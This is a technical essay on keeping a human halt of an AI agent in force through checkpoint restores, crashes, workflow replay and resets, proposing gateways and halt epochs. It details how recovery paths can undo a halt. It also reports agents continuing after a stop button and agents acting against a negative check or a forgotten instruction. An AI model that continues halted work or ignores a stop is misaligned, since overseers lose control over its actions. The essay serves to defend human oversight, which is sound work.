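# Whether a human halt on AI agents survives checkpoint restores, crashes and workflow replay

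## How halted agent work can start again

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks actions and other software carries them out. Some of those actions are *effects*, changes outside the agent's own state, such as a payment, an email or a file write on another system. People sometimes need to stop an agent before it causes more effects. A *run* is one execution of an agent on a task, including whatever it has saved, and a *halt* is a human decision that one or more runs must take no further action. Keeping the work stopped is harder than ending the process, because much of the software around agents exists to resume interrupted work, and a killed process looks a lot like a crashed one.

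Agents save their work because they run for a long time. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) notes that many now work for hours on one task. Some wait far longer. In *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency*, published on the blog of Restate, a maker of recovery software, van Dongen (2026) describes a typical production agent that pays for every model call, sends emails and payments, and then waits three days for a person to click approve. Servers restart and new versions of the code go out in the meantime. AWS's *AGENTREL03-BP03 Implement comprehensive state management and checkpoint-based recovery* argues for saving state because an agent without it must start over after each failure, however late the failure comes.

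### Snapshots and replay

Engineers had two ways to restart halted work long before AI agents. *A survey of rollback-recovery protocols in message-passing systems* (2002) sorts recovery methods into checkpoint-based and log-based, and agent software uses much the same two approaches.

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of an agent's state from which a run can continue. To *restore* is to load a checkpoint, the latest or an earlier one, and continue from it. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined twelve systems and found that some copy only the framework's own state (conversation, intermediate results, pending steps), others copy the project files the agent works on, and a few copy a whole sandbox with its memory and running processes. Even the broadest checkpoint leaves out the outside world, so restoring it does not unsend an email. Checkpoints often contain a *persisted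 plan*, meaning saved instructions about what comes next (pending steps, task lists, queued messages, scheduled jobs). This plan causes a restored run to start working again.

Checkpoints are saved between steps and don't record progress within a step. In van Dongen's example, a tool has to call an API, send an email and write to a database, but the process crashes after the email is sent. Restarting from the checkpoint runs all three actions from the beginning, which repeats the API call and the email.

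*Durable execution* is the finer-grained alternative, in which the system records a program's completed steps so that it can continue the program after a crash. The *workflow history* is the ordered record of events and step results. *Replay* rebuilds a run's state by executing its code again while taking finished steps' results from that history. In TanStack's *Replay and Resume*, when the code reaches a step, the engine searches the history for that step's identifier. If it finds a result, it returns the result without running the step; otherwise, it runs the step and appends the outcome to the history.

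Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* describes what happens when a worker (the process that executes the code) crashes. The service waits for a timeout, ten seconds by default, and schedules the task again. A worker then fetches the event history and reruns the code with its original input, using stored results for the steps already finished. When it reaches the end of the history, it starts executing new steps. Temporal says progress resumes "as if the failure never occurred". This is useful after a server failure, but it also restarts work that someone tried to halt by killing the worker.

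Replay requires the code to reach the same steps in the same order every time, so the code may not directly look up an outside fact that could have changed. TanStack's remedy is to fetch such a fact inside a recorded step, and the engine returns the recorded answer on replay. If that step checked a halt flag and found no halt, replay will return "no halt" again, even if someone has set the flag since.

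### A halt at 10:07

Suppose an agent is paying forty supplier invoices. At 10:00, with twelve paid, the framework saves a checkpoint in which invoice 13 is next. The agent pays 13 and 14. At 10:07 an accountant notices that the suppliers' bank details look wrong and halts the run, and the agent stops. At 10:20 the machine crashes for an unrelated reason. At 10:30 recovery software loads the newest checkpoint, the one from 10:00, and the agent pays invoice 13 a second time, despite the halt.

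The 10:00 checkpoint cannot contain the halt, because the accountant had not yet decided on it. A faithful restore therefore brings back a run with no record of the halt, even though every component worked as designed. The newest checkpoint will usually predate the halt unless the halt itself triggers a save, because many frameworks save when a step completes and a halted run completes no steps. Even a save at 10:07 would not prevent this, since the 10:00 copy still exists and someone can load it. Wu and colleagues found that some frameworks set no default limit on how many old checkpoints they keep.

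Invoice 13 also gets paid twice, which is a separate and better-studied fault. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a point before a transfer at a simulated bank. All ten trials produced a duplicate payment, compared with none in ten runs without a restore. But a system that eliminated all duplicates could still pay invoice 15, the payment the accountant had meant to prevent.

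The same paper contains the closest experimental analogue to a lost halt. An agent received a single-use approval token from a manager and used it, and the experimenters then restored the agent to the point just after the token arrived. An approval service that checked only the token's signature accepted it again in both trials. A service that kept its own list of used tokens refused every reuse. Two trials against a simulated service are weak evidence of how often this happens, but the mechanism is clear. The agent used the token after the checkpoint, so only a record outside the checkpoint preserved that fact. A halt is similar because it also withdraws permission after the checkpoint. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, warns in general terms that recovery can re-grant a revoked permission. It found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it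 covered, so few people have been able to look for this problem.

### Routes back to running

A *recovery path* is any route by which saved work starts running again. A crash followed by a restore is one of several.

| Recovery path | What happens | Who or what triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash restart | The process starts again and picks up its saved work | A supervisor or the hosting platform |
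| Replay | The code runs again against the workflow history | The orchestration service, after a crash, a restart or a reassigned task |
| Restore of an earlier checkpoint | The run continues from an older saved state | A person who rewinds it, or the framework after an error |
| Retry | A failed step, or the whole failed run, goes again | A retry policy, a queue, or a caller that got no answer |
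| Reset | The run goes back to an earlier point in its history and continues from there | Usually an operator, for instance after repairing faulty code |
| Scheduled wake-up | A sleeping run continues, or a new run takes up saved tasks | A timer, a calendar schedule or an awaited message |

A *supervisor* is a program that restarts another program when it stops, such as systemd, which manages services on most Linux machines. Recovery needs a supervisor or something like it because, as van Dongen points out, a recovery library stops when its process does. Some agent platforms resume work themselves. After a restart, OpenClaw's gateway starts a continuation turn so that the agent picks up where it left off. *Temporal Time Traveling*, from Keith Tenzer's blog, lists reset among the ordinary uses of replay, alongside recovery from failures.

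In most of these rows, no one needs to be present at 10:30 for the work to restart. If someone is, it may be an engineer who rewinds the run to fix an unrelated error and doesn't know about the accountant's decision. A scheduled wake-up can restart the run even without the crash, if the run set a timer for 10:30 before it stopped.

*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) treats continuing after an interrupt, a crash or an explicit restore as a single operation, the resume. An interrupt, as the paper uses the term, pauses a run until an expected answer arrives and restarts it, whereas a run that is halted isn't waiting for an answer.

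### The survival condition

Write t_c for the time of the checkpoint, t_r for the time of the recovery, and H(t) for the set of halts in force at time t that cover the run. A halt survives recovery when the system meets this condition:

After a run recovers at time t_r, it may produce effects only if no halt is in force at that time (H(t_r) = ∅). The system must confirm this before the run's first effect after recovery.

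A recovery must apply the halts in force when it happens, not those in force when the checkpoint was saved. In the invoice case, H(10:00) is empty and H(10:30) contains the accountant's halt. A restore that adds no check of its own in effect uses H(t_c), which here is H(10:00), so it finds no halt and proceeds.

Wu and colleagues generalize this. A recovered agent combines internal state s from t_c with the outside world W as it stands at t_r. They define a compatibility test Γ(s, W), which equals 1 when the assumptions in the saved state hold in that world. The test equals 1 at t_c but may equal 0 by t_r because the world has changed, a failure they call external state mismatch. "This run may continue" is one assumption in the saved state, and a halt makes it false. Wu and colleagues confirmed mismatches in 198 of 1,735 executions across five frameworks. Most kinds of mismatch don't involve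 halts, so this figure doesn't estimate how often halts get lost, but it does suggest that the saved state and the outside world diverge in ordinary use.

Zhang and Liu (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* by asking who may grant permission to continue, and when. They answer that the system decides at the time of failure, based on the evidence and policy then current, and that a checkpoint never carries permanent permission. Refusing to continue counts as a correct outcome. Their file-editing tests also suggest that a lost halt could go unnoticed, because a restore could be exact and the finished document valid even though the policy had excluded the starting point. Similarly, an agent that loses a halt and pays all forty invoices by 10:35 will appear to have recovered successfully.

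A resume that ignores a halt could look correct under the six properties Khan specifies. These include that no effect fires twice and that the system never stores an invalid checkpoint, but none concerns a halt. One of them, recovery determinism, conflicts with honoring a halt if read narrowly. It requires two recoveries from identical logs to make identical decisions about which tasks to skip and which to run. Yet a recovery from the 10:00 state should go ahead at 10:05, before the halt, but not at 10:30, after it. Both requirements can be met only if the halt counts as part of the stored state that the decision depends on.

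That stored part is the *halt record*, which shows that a halt is in force, whom it covers, who issued it, when and why. To *lift* a halt means to end it through an explicit, recorded act. A *latched halt* stays in force until someone lifts it. An *expiring halt* ends by itself after a set time. The "pause" in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) can be an expiring halt, since it takes an optional timeout after which execution resumes. If the accountant's halt had been set to expire after twenty minutes, it would have ended at 10:27, H(10:30) would have been empty, and the payment at 10:30 would technically have met the condition.

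A system can also enforce a halt with a *halt epoch*, a number that only rises. Each halt raises the minimum epoch that a run must carry, so the system refuses older saved runs. If the 10:00 checkpoint carries epoch 4 and the halt raises the minimum to 5, the system refuses the run restored from that checkpoint at 10:30. Distributed systems already use rising numbers to shut out "zombie" processes, which resume after their replacements have started. An experiment in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) used a similar method, but with a fresh identifier for each attempt instead of a rising number. After the experiment killed a worker and a replacement took over, the system rejected a reply that carried the dead worker's identifier.

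### Stored, read, and able to block

In that experiment, the kill stopped the work only briefly. A supervisor noted the signal, and the replacement finished the task. An accountant who halts a run by killing its process may get the same result. So three separate questions apply to any halt: did the system store it, does every recovery path read it, and does reading it block effects?

When an agent's process has stopped, it is easy to assume that the decision to halt it was stored. In Google Cloud's *Agent Lifecycle*, the commands to stop and to suspend an agent both tear down its container and differ only in the intent they record, so an operator can't tell from the missing container which command was used.

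The system has to check for a halt on every path in the table, because any one path that skips the check can restart the run. For example, a check in the crash-restart code doesn't stop a timer from restarting it.

A halt can visibly fail to block an agent's actions. In *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that an agent said it had stopped, then immediately started a new task and kept running commands. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes the general problem that other software may still carry out instructions a model has already issued after someone stops it from generating output. The check therefore has to happen after the agent issues an instruction and before other software carries it out. The check can't undo earlier actions, so the accountant will have to recover the money for invoices 13 and 14 by other means.

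### Why a willing model does not help

A well-trained model will usually stop when a person tells it to, but it can respond only to what is in its context, the text it receives with each call. The context restored from 10:00 contains a list of invoices and no stop instruction, so the model cannot be relied on to halt the restored work.

Studies of *compaction*, in which software replaces a long conversation with a short summary, show that agents follow an instruction far more reliably when it is still in their context. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models workplace rules and later asked them for something the rules forbade. No model broke a rule that was in its context, but after compaction the models broke the rules in 30% of episodes. One model broke a rule in 60% of trials when Chen removed the rule from its summary, and in none when Chen restored it. In *Lost in Context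 Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted no emails before compaction, but in 30 sessions it deleted some afterward. In 28 of those 30, the summary had lost the instruction to wait.

A restore is worse than compaction because a checkpoint saved before the halt never contains the instruction, whereas a summary sometimes keeps it (in 25 of 100 sessions for Wang and colleagues). Adding the instruction back to the restored context would help, but when Wang and colleagues repeated theirs after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Software that can add the instruction must already have read the halt record, so it could refuse to start the run instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to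 build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the surrounding system. The possible loss of the instruction during recovery is a reason to follow this advice even if the model never resists shutdown.

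## Choosing where to record the halt

At 10:30 the recovery software has to read the decision the accountant made at 10:07, so the halt record must be stored where the crash did not erase it and the restore does not overwrite it. A builder can put it in the agent process's memory, the agent's checkpoint, the workflow history, or a separate store that the agent's recovery paths do not modify.

### What a restore brings back

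Wu and colleagues' model of recovery helps with this choice. It divides an agent system into components P₁ to Pₙ, such as the main agent, a subagent, the conversation, the project files or a running tool. Each component changes state at its own pace. A checkpoint holds one saved state for each component in a set K. Everything beyond the agent system, including bank accounts, mailboxes and remote databases, is the outside world, W.

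When someone restores the checkpoint at t_r, the run continues from a mixture:

- Components in K return to their states at t_c.
- Components outside K may keep their current state, fall back to an earlier one, or rebuild their state from another source.
- W does not roll back.

A halt record inside K therefore reverts to its state at t_c, when there was no halt. Whether a record outside K survives depends on how the component holding it recovers. Only a record in W is sure to be there at t_r.

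Two of the five failure types that Wu and colleagues identify also fit halts, though this is an inference from their model because they did not test halts. One is *incomplete coverage*, in which the checkpoint leaves out internal state that the resumed run needs. An example is a halt flag kept in process memory when the checkpoint saves only the conversation and the pending steps. If the process crashes, its replacement starts with the flag unset. If someone rewinds the conversation while the process is still running, the flag stays set, but only because the process kept it in memory. A builder who tests only by rewinding a live agent could therefore wrongly conclude that the halt would also survive a crash.

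The other is *external mismatch*, which occurs when the halt is newer than the checkpoint, even if the halt's record is safe in W. The restored run will still pay invoice 13 unless software compares its saved state with that record. Wu and colleagues found no general mechanism for rechecking outside dependencies on restore in any of the systems they reviewed.

To measure how often recovery goes wrong, they took 347 task traces from two benchmarks: 241 from Terminal-Bench, which covers work such as programming and system configuration, and 106 from AgentBench, which covers shell commands, databases and a simulated household. They used five systems: the agent frameworks LangGraph and CrewAI, which save their own state; the agents Hermes and Cline, which save project files; and E2B, a cloud sandbox service that can save a sandbox's files and memory together. In each of the resulting 1,735 executions,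 they picked a checkpoint at random, restored it with the system's own recovery mechanism, and reran the work that followed.

| Failure after the restore | Executions, out of 1,735 |
|---|---|
| Incomplete coverage: the checkpoint leaves out internal state that the run needs | 1,166 (67.2%) |
| Inconsistent checkpoint: the saved parts come from different moments | 489 (28.2%) |
| External mismatch: the outside world no longer fits the saved state | 198 (11.4%) |
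| Divergent replay: the agent takes a different path when it repeats the work | 1,174 (67.7%) |
| Unrecorded effect: the restored state has no trace of an effect that already happened | 40 (2.3%) |

Software agents did most of the detection, but Wu and colleagues also labeled every case by hand and reported 98.7% precision and 99.9% recall. Unrecorded effects were rare mainly because few tasks acted on outside services, so an agent that pays invoices would probably have more.

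The differences between systems matter more for halts than the totals do. E2B had no incomplete coverage, though it still had external mismatches in 55 executions. Each of the other four systems had incomplete coverage in at least 254 of 347 executions. Snapshotting the whole sandbox does not protect a halt flag kept in memory. If the flag was unset at 10:00, restoring a snapshot from that time unsets it again, which removes the halt more reliably than a narrower checkpoint would.

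CrewAI had no external mismatches. Wu and colleagues say this is because it saves checkpoints at the start of a task, before the agent depends on anything external. That timing would not protect a halt, because even a run's first step depends on permission to continue.

### The four places compared

In the table below, "kept" means that recovery software can still read the halt record. The last column applies when the database holds the checkpoints and workflow history, and the backup is older than the halt.

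| Where the halt record is | Crash | Replay | Restore of an earlier checkpoint | Restore of the whole database from backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process memory | Lost | Lost if a new process does the replay | Kept only if the process stays alive and the checkpoint leaves out its memory | Kept only if the process stays alive |
| Inside the checkpoint | Kept only if the halt triggered a save and recovery loads that save | Not read, because replay uses the history | Lost | Lost |
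| Workflow history | Kept | Kept | Kept if the history stays whole; lost if the run also goes back to an earlier event | Lost |
| Separate store | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept if the backup leaves the store out; otherwise lost |

Saving the halt in the checkpoint with the run's state preserves the exact point where the work stopped, which helps whoever later lifts the halt. But checkpoints saved before the halt don't contain it. An operator could try to add it to all of them, but there may be many, and missing one is enough to lose the halt.

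The workflow history is a better place to record the halt, because replay rebuilds the run from it. Temporal, for example, records a pause as an event in the history. But each history covers only one run. To halt every agent that pays suppliers, someone has to add the halt to each run's history, and they can't do that in advance for a run scheduled to start at midnight, because it has no history yet.

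A separate store can hold one halt record that covers a whole set of runs, including future ones. Rewinding a run leaves that record unchanged. Similarly, the approval service in Zheng and colleagues' experiment rejected used tokens after a restore because it kept its own list of them.

The halt record is separate from the checkpoints only if operators can restore one without the other. LangGraph can save its checkpoints in a PostgreSQL database, and a team might reasonably add a table of halts to the same database. Loading an old checkpoint would leave that table unchanged, but restoring the database from last night's backup would roll back both the checkpoints and the halts, erasing the 10:07 halt.

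### From an in-memory interrupt to a durable one

The agent framework Helix moved its stop signal out of process memory in version 7, according to Helix Agents' *Interrupt and Resume*. In version 6, the server that received an interrupt looked for the run in a map in its own memory. If a different process was running the agent, the server returned a 503 error and the interrupt never reached the run. An in-memory halt can therefore fail without any crash if the request goes to the wrong server.

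Version 7 writes the interrupt request to the state store instead. Any process can accept the request, and whichever process is running the agent picks it up at the next checkpoint. If that takes longer than about ten seconds, the caller gets a 504 timeout. The timeout doesn't mean the halt failed, because the request stays in the store and still takes effect later.

The change made the request durable, but it did not turn an interrupt into a latched halt. Helix Agents lists "interrupted" as a resumable status. It also lists "running", because a run may keep that status after its process crashes. A recovery script that resumes every resumable run would therefore restart one that someone had interrupted on purpose.

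Helix also has a harder stop, the abort, which its guide describes as failing the agent permanently. But the same guide documents a method for retrying failed runs and a way to resume them from an earlier checkpoint. For an abort to work as a halt, the retry and resume methods would have to check a halt record before doing anything. Helix also keeps checkpoints and interrupt requests in the same state store, so restoring an old backup of that store would erase any requests made since the backup.

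### Reading the record before each effect

Keeping a record of the halt is useless if the software that carries out actions doesn't check it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found a similar gap in five systems that give agents long-term memory. These systems mark an outdated fact as revoked but keep it. The researchers loaded each system with a revoked policy and its replacement, then tested retrieval and the agents' behavior across nine scenarios and nine models. None enforced the revocation by default. The revoked policy ranked above its replacement in the retrieval results and led agents to take the unsafe action. The researchers' remedy was a guard between the agent and its memory that withholds revoked records.

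For halts, the equivalent guard is a *gateway*, software that every tool call must pass through before it can have an effect. The gateway reads the halt record and blocks the call if a halt covers the run. A check at startup would satisfy the survival condition for halts issued before the recovery, but it would miss one issued a minute later. Each recovery path would also need its own copy of the startup check, whereas every path has to go through the gateway to pay an invoice.

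Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, compared the two approaches in their recovery system, ARGUS. One version relied on permissions fixed for the session, and the other rechecked current permissions at every sensitive operation. They tested both on file changes, uploads, database queries and payments, and changed the permissions between planning a recovery and executing it. The version with fixed permissions refused none of the 112 operations that relied on outdated authority, while the rechecking version refused all of them. Sixteen of those were plain revocations, the case closest to a halt. The rechecking version also allowed the recovery in all 16 cases where the permission was still valid.

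These results show that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't show how it would perform in a large deployment. The tests ran locally, and a script chose the steps instead of a language model.

The gateway also has to block the call itself, not just tell the model about the halt. In 68 of the 1,296 runs in another experiment by Ma and colleagues, agents received a valid negative result from a verification tool and went ahead with the unprotected operation anyway.

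### The halt epoch

The gateway must be able to tell whether a halt applies to a call. Matching on a run's identifier is fragile because recovery can change the identifier. E2B restores a snapshot by creating a new sandbox, and it can create several from the same snapshot. When Helix runs on Temporal, resuming creates a new workflow execution. A halt record that names only the old sandbox or execution could miss the new one.

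A halt epoch avoids this problem, because every copy of a run carries the number saved in the checkpoint it came from. If that number is e and the store's minimum at time t is m(t), the gateway allows an effect only if

e ≥ m(t).

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) uses a similar number for permissions in general. In its example, a trading agent's order is approved under epoch 41 and waits in a queue. New evidence then leads the system to cut the agent's trading limit, which advances the epoch to 42. A check at execution refuses the order, even though it was valid when queued.

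With the same numbers, the supplier payments go like this:

| Time | Event | Run carries | Minimum | Next payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The framework saves a checkpoint | 41 | 41 | Allowed |
| 10:07 | The accountant halts the run | 41 | 42 | Refused |
| 10:30 | Recovery software restores the 10:00 checkpoint | 41 | 42 | Refused |
| 11:15 | The accountant lifts the halt, and the system issues 42 to a corrected copy of the run | 42 | 42 | Allowed |
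| 11:20 | An engineer restores the 10:00 checkpoint by mistake | 41 | 42 | Refused |

At 10:30 the gateway refuses invoice 13. If the agent skips to invoice 14 or tries to email the supplier, the gateway compares 41 with 42 again and refuses. In the original story, the halt disappeared because the checkpoint was old. Here an old checkpoint carries an old number, which the gateway refuses, so nobody has to find and edit every copy.

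As the last row shows, an epoch also lets whoever lifts the halt choose which saved state to continue from, by issuing the new number to that state and leaving the others unusable. Some saved states are still unfit to continue from after the halt is lifted. The 10:00 checkpoint, for example, would still pay invoices 13 and 14 twice. Zhang and Liu describe a document whose approved version is in an earlier checkpoint, while the newest contains an edit that failed its check, so restoring the newest would be wrong.

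The scheme fails if recovery code gives each restored run the current minimum, because the run from 10:00 would then receive 42 and start paying. Shajari rules this out for permissions, where a stale authorization never refreshes in place and the operation has to go through full authorization again. Similarly, a halted run should get a new number only when the halt is lifted. The system should then save a checkpoint with that number before the run acts, because a crash would otherwise return the run to 41. The number also needs protection, such as a digital signature, because an agent that can edit its own saved files could raise it.

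An epoch alone will not stop a new run. A scheduled job might start one at midnight, give it the number 42, and hand it the remaining invoices from the persisted plan. The service that issues numbers therefore also has to read the halt record, and refuse to issue a number while a halt covers the new run.

A builder also has to decide how much one number covers. Shajari's prototype keeps a single epoch for all of an agent's authority under a given principal (the person or organization it acts for), so any change invalidates all its pending actions, including unrelated ones. He suggests narrower epochs, such as one per task or resource, but has not built them. For halts, a run could carry separate numbers for itself, its type of agent and the whole organization, and the gateway would require every number to meet its minimum. The accountant could then halt one run without stopping the rest,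 and a security team could still halt everything.

Shajari tested his prototype only on trading, at a local gateway in front of a simulated broker. His rule accepts only numbers equal to the current epoch, whereas a minimum would also accept higher ones. This difference matters if the store itself is restored to an earlier state.

### The cost of an extra read

Forty payments now need forty reads of the halt store. A read usually takes milliseconds and a model call takes seconds, so the reads will hardly slow a single agent. Thousands of agents may put a noticeable load on the store, which the gateway could reduce by reusing each result for a while.

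If the gateway reuses a read of the halt record for c seconds, a run can start new effects for up to c seconds after the halt. An agent that pays the remaining 28 invoices in five minutes makes a payment about every 11 seconds, so reusing a read for a minute could let five or six more payments through. A builder can choose c based on how many effects of each kind the organization could tolerate after a halt. For large payments that number may be zero, which requires a fresh read before each payment.

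The gateway should also discard saved answers after any restore. If the gateway runs inside the sandbox, a snapshot of the whole sandbox can include the gateway's memory, and restoring it can bring back a "no halt" answer from 10:00.

Even with a fresh read, the accountant may halt the run after the gateway has read the store but before the bank receives the payment. One last payment may then still be on its way when the accountant's screen shows that the halt is in force. Shajari acknowledges that a comparison made in advance cannot close this gap if the outside service doesn't cooperate. Closing it requires the check and the effect to happen in one transaction, or the bank to check the number itself. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) documents a similar delay in current agent frameworks, where a tool's effect could occur after the caller had seen that the run was canceled.

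### When the gateway cannot reach the store

The store or the network will eventually fail, and the gateway will then have to either refuse effects or allow them without an answer from the store. The designs above refuse them. ARGUS refused 112 operations, including 16 for which the authorization service was unavailable, and Shajari's rule refuses any number that the gateway cannot verify.

If agents refuse to continue when they can't check for a halt, an outage of one store stops every agent that depends on it, including those nobody halted. Some work is also worse half done than finished. For example, an agent that has taken money out of one account but not yet paid it into another should probably complete the transfer.

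Still, refusing irreversible effects is the better default when the halt store is unavailable. If the store shares a machine or a network with the agent, the crash that triggers a recovery may also take down the store. Allowing effects during the outage would then disable the halt just when a restored run is most likely to need stopping. Paying an invoice an hour late is also less harmful than sending a fraudster money that may never be recovered.

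The choice doesn't have to be the same for every run and every action. A run that was already working could continue for a few seconds on its last answer, which is the same tolerance as c above. A run that has just recovered should not continue until the system confirms that no halt is in force. Reads can often continue when writes cannot. Zhang and Liu make this distinction for retries, where repeating a read may be fine but repeating a tool call could duplicate an operation. Exceptions such as the half-finished transfer are best listed before an outage.

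Including a reason in the refusal also helps. Ma and colleagues made a protective service fail and had their gateway block unsafe steps. GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks when the gateway returned only a generic message, and 21 of 33 when it returned guidance on permitted alternatives. A halted run has no permitted alternative, and its task should be left unfinished. A run that is only waiting for the store should receive a different message, with instructions to hold the action and try again later.

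### When someone restores the halt store

The halt store is itself a database, and an operator may have to restore it from a backup. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 bug report about such a restore in HashiCorp Vault, a system that stores passwords and access tokens. A user reported that a single-use token reappeared after the restore and that nobody could then revoke it. The user had created the snapshot with that same token, so the snapshot presumably captured it before Vault marked it as used. Vault kept its own record of tokens, as the approval service in Zheng and colleagues' experiment did, but that record failed because the restore returned it to an earlier state too.

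According to HashiCorp's *Restore a Vault snapshot*, an operator who rebuilds Vault receives a new root token, which grants full access, to carry out the restore. HashiCorp describes this token as temporary because the snapshot will overwrite it. If a halt store works the same way, restoring a midnight backup would overwrite a halt recorded at 10:07. The minimum would return to 41, and the gateway would let the restored run pay.

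An outdated store can also stop work that should continue. *What is a snapshot*, a discussion on HashiCorp's forum, describes what can happen when someone starts a new server from an old Vault snapshot. The new server has no record of recent renewals, so it may treat credentials as expired and delete them while applications are still using them. HashiCorp therefore tells operators to isolate test copies from the network. Restoring an old halt store could bring back halts that people had already lifted, and a live gateway should never read from a test copy of the store.

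Several precautions reduce the risk. The halt store can have its own backups, so that restoring the agents' database doesn't affect it. After restoring the halt store itself, an operator can raise every minimum far above any number the store could have issued since the backup, say from 41 to 10,000. All existing runs are then refused until someone has reviewed them. This is disruptive, but it loses no halt that covers an existing run. The operator should also block new runs until the review is done, because the restored store no longer has the records that would have stopped them from starting.

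A gateway can catch some rollbacks if it saves the highest minimum it has read. If that value is 42 and the store now returns 41, the store has gone backward, and the gateway should refuse effects until a person investigates. Shajari's equality test also catches this rollback if a run carries 42, because 42 doesn't match the store's 41. Neither check works if the gateway's saved value comes from the same midnight backup and no run has yet received 42. The gateway should therefore keep its value on a different system from the store, with a different backup schedule.

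## Keeping a halt in force when a workflow history is replayed or reset

Replay reuses the results of finished steps, so a run can continue despite a halt even when the halt store is intact and the code checks it.

### The recorded halt check

Suppose the supplier payments run as a workflow whose first step reads the halt store:

```
halted = step("check-halt", read_halt_store)
if halted: stop
for invoice in invoices:
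    step("pay-" + invoice.number, pay, invoice)
```

The run starts at 9:50, finds no halt and begins paying. At 10:07, after invoice 14, the accountant enters a halt in the store and an engineer kills the process. At 10:30 a new worker starts and replays the run:

1. The worker fetches the history, which holds "no halt" for `check-halt` and a receipt for each payment from `pay-1` to `pay-14`.
2. It runs the code from the first line. The engine finds a result for `check-halt` and returns "no halt" without reading the store.
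3. The engine returns the fourteen receipts, and no money moves.
4. The history has no result for `pay-15`, so the engine runs that step and the bank pays invoice 15.

Replay avoids the second payment of invoice 13 that the restored checkpoint caused, but it still makes the payment the accountant meant to prevent. Every later replay will get the same result from `check-halt`, no matter how long the halt has been in the store.

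Developers can introduce this bug by following instructions such as TanStack's advice on flag lookups. The guidance for DBOS, a library that keeps workflow state in a Postgres database, is likewise to put API calls in steps so that recovery can reuse the results. Reusing a result is right for a feature flag, which should keep the value it had when the run began, but a halt check needs the current value.

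Other recorded answers become outdated in the same way. TanStack's engine also saves approvals, so a manager's "approved" from 9:55 counts again at 10:30. An agent's model calls can be recorded too. Restate's *A remote control for your agents* (2026) describes an engine that saves each step of an agent's work in a journal and uses the journal for recovery. Replay may therefore return the model's old decision to pay invoice 15 without calling the model, so the model cannot respond to a stop instruction.

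Checking again before each invoice reduces the number of invoices that can be paid after a halt, but one can still get through. Suppose `check-15` returns "no halt" at 10:06, but the bank's server is down and `pay-15` has to wait for a retry. If a halt is set before the workflow replays at 10:30, the replay still reuses the answer from 10:06 and pays invoice 15. `check-16` has no recorded answer, so it reads the store and stops the run. In TanStack, each check also needs its own name, because a loop that named every check `check-halt` would keep getting the first answer, even without a crash.

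If the workflow's code reads the store outside any step, on replay it would find the halt and stop before `pay-1`, although the history shows fourteen payments. An engine that compares the replay with the history will report a non-deterministic error and block the run. No more payments go out, but Temporal's *Interrupt a Workflow Execution* recommends a reset for runs stuck on this kind of error. An engineer might then reset the run as a routine repair and restart the halted work.

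The correction is to put the check inside the function that makes the payment:

```
for invoice in invoices:
    step("pay-" + invoice.number, pay_unless_halted, invoice)

pay_unless_halted(invoice):
    if read_halt_store() != "no halt": refuse
    pay(invoice)
```

The halt check now runs inside the payment function instead of as its own step, so the history holds no separate check result to reuse. For finished payments, the engine returns the recorded receipt without calling the function. For invoice 15, which is still unpaid, it calls the function, which reads the store before paying. A gateway outside the function makes the same check and also covers steps whose author forgot to include it.

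A saved refusal can also outlast the halt, because TanStack's engine rethrows recorded errors on replay. If the engine saved the refusal as the final result of `pay-15`, the run would still fail there after the accountant lifted the halt. The function should instead report a temporary failure that the engine will retry, with a retry limit longer than any halt is likely to last.

### Pausing a run in Temporal

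The other correction is to enforce the halt in the server that hands out work. In Temporal, a *workflow task* is a request for a worker to advance the workflow's code, and an *activity* is a step, such as a payment, that may act on the outside world. Temporal's *Workflow Pause* describes a command that stops the server from handing out new tasks of either kind for one run. A worker that starts after a crash should therefore receive no task for the paused run and not need to replay it.

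Temporal's server records the pause in the run's history with an identity, a reason and a request ID, which is most of what a halt record needs. However, the client supplies the identity and could enter any name. According to the release notes, version 1.31 of the server adds a separate field that the server fills in from the caller's authenticated login. An operator has to turn this field on, and it is worth enabling if anyone may later dispute who lifted a halt.

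Pause itself is not yet a standard feature. It is invite-only on Temporal's cloud service, and teams that host their own server need version 1.30 or later with a setting enabled. These are its effects:

| Part of the run | During the pause | After unpause |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow code | Makes no progress | Continues from its existing state |
| Activities already running | Can finish, fail or time out | The code processes the outcome |
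| New activities and retries | Do not start | Can start |
| Child workflows | Keep running | Keep running |
| Timers | Keep counting | The code handles any that fired |
| Timeouts | Keep counting | Keep counting |
| Signals (messages to the run) | The server stores them | The code handles them |
| Queries and updates | The server rejects them | The server accepts them again |
| Cancel request | The server stores it | Takes effect |
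| Terminate request | Ends the run immediately | Not applicable |

How much the pause stops depends on how the developer divided the work into activities. If each payment is a separate activity and they run one at a time, at most one more payment goes out after 10:07. If a single activity contains the agent's whole loop, it can pay all 26 remaining invoices while the run's status is "Paused". Temporal doesn't show when the activities already running have finished.

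Operators can also pause an individual activity. According to Temporal's *Activity Operations*, the pause request reaches running code through the *heartbeat*, a progress report that a long activity sends to the server. An activity that sends no heartbeats keeps running, and one that sends them may still finish instead of stopping. A successful response means only that the server accepted the request.

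Activity pauses are also a poor way to record the decision to halt. The server does not write them to the workflow history, and the evidence of a pause disappears when the activity completes. If someone requests an activity reset while a pause request is pending, the reset takes precedence. An activity pause is useful for interrupting a step, but the halt needs to be recorded elsewhere.

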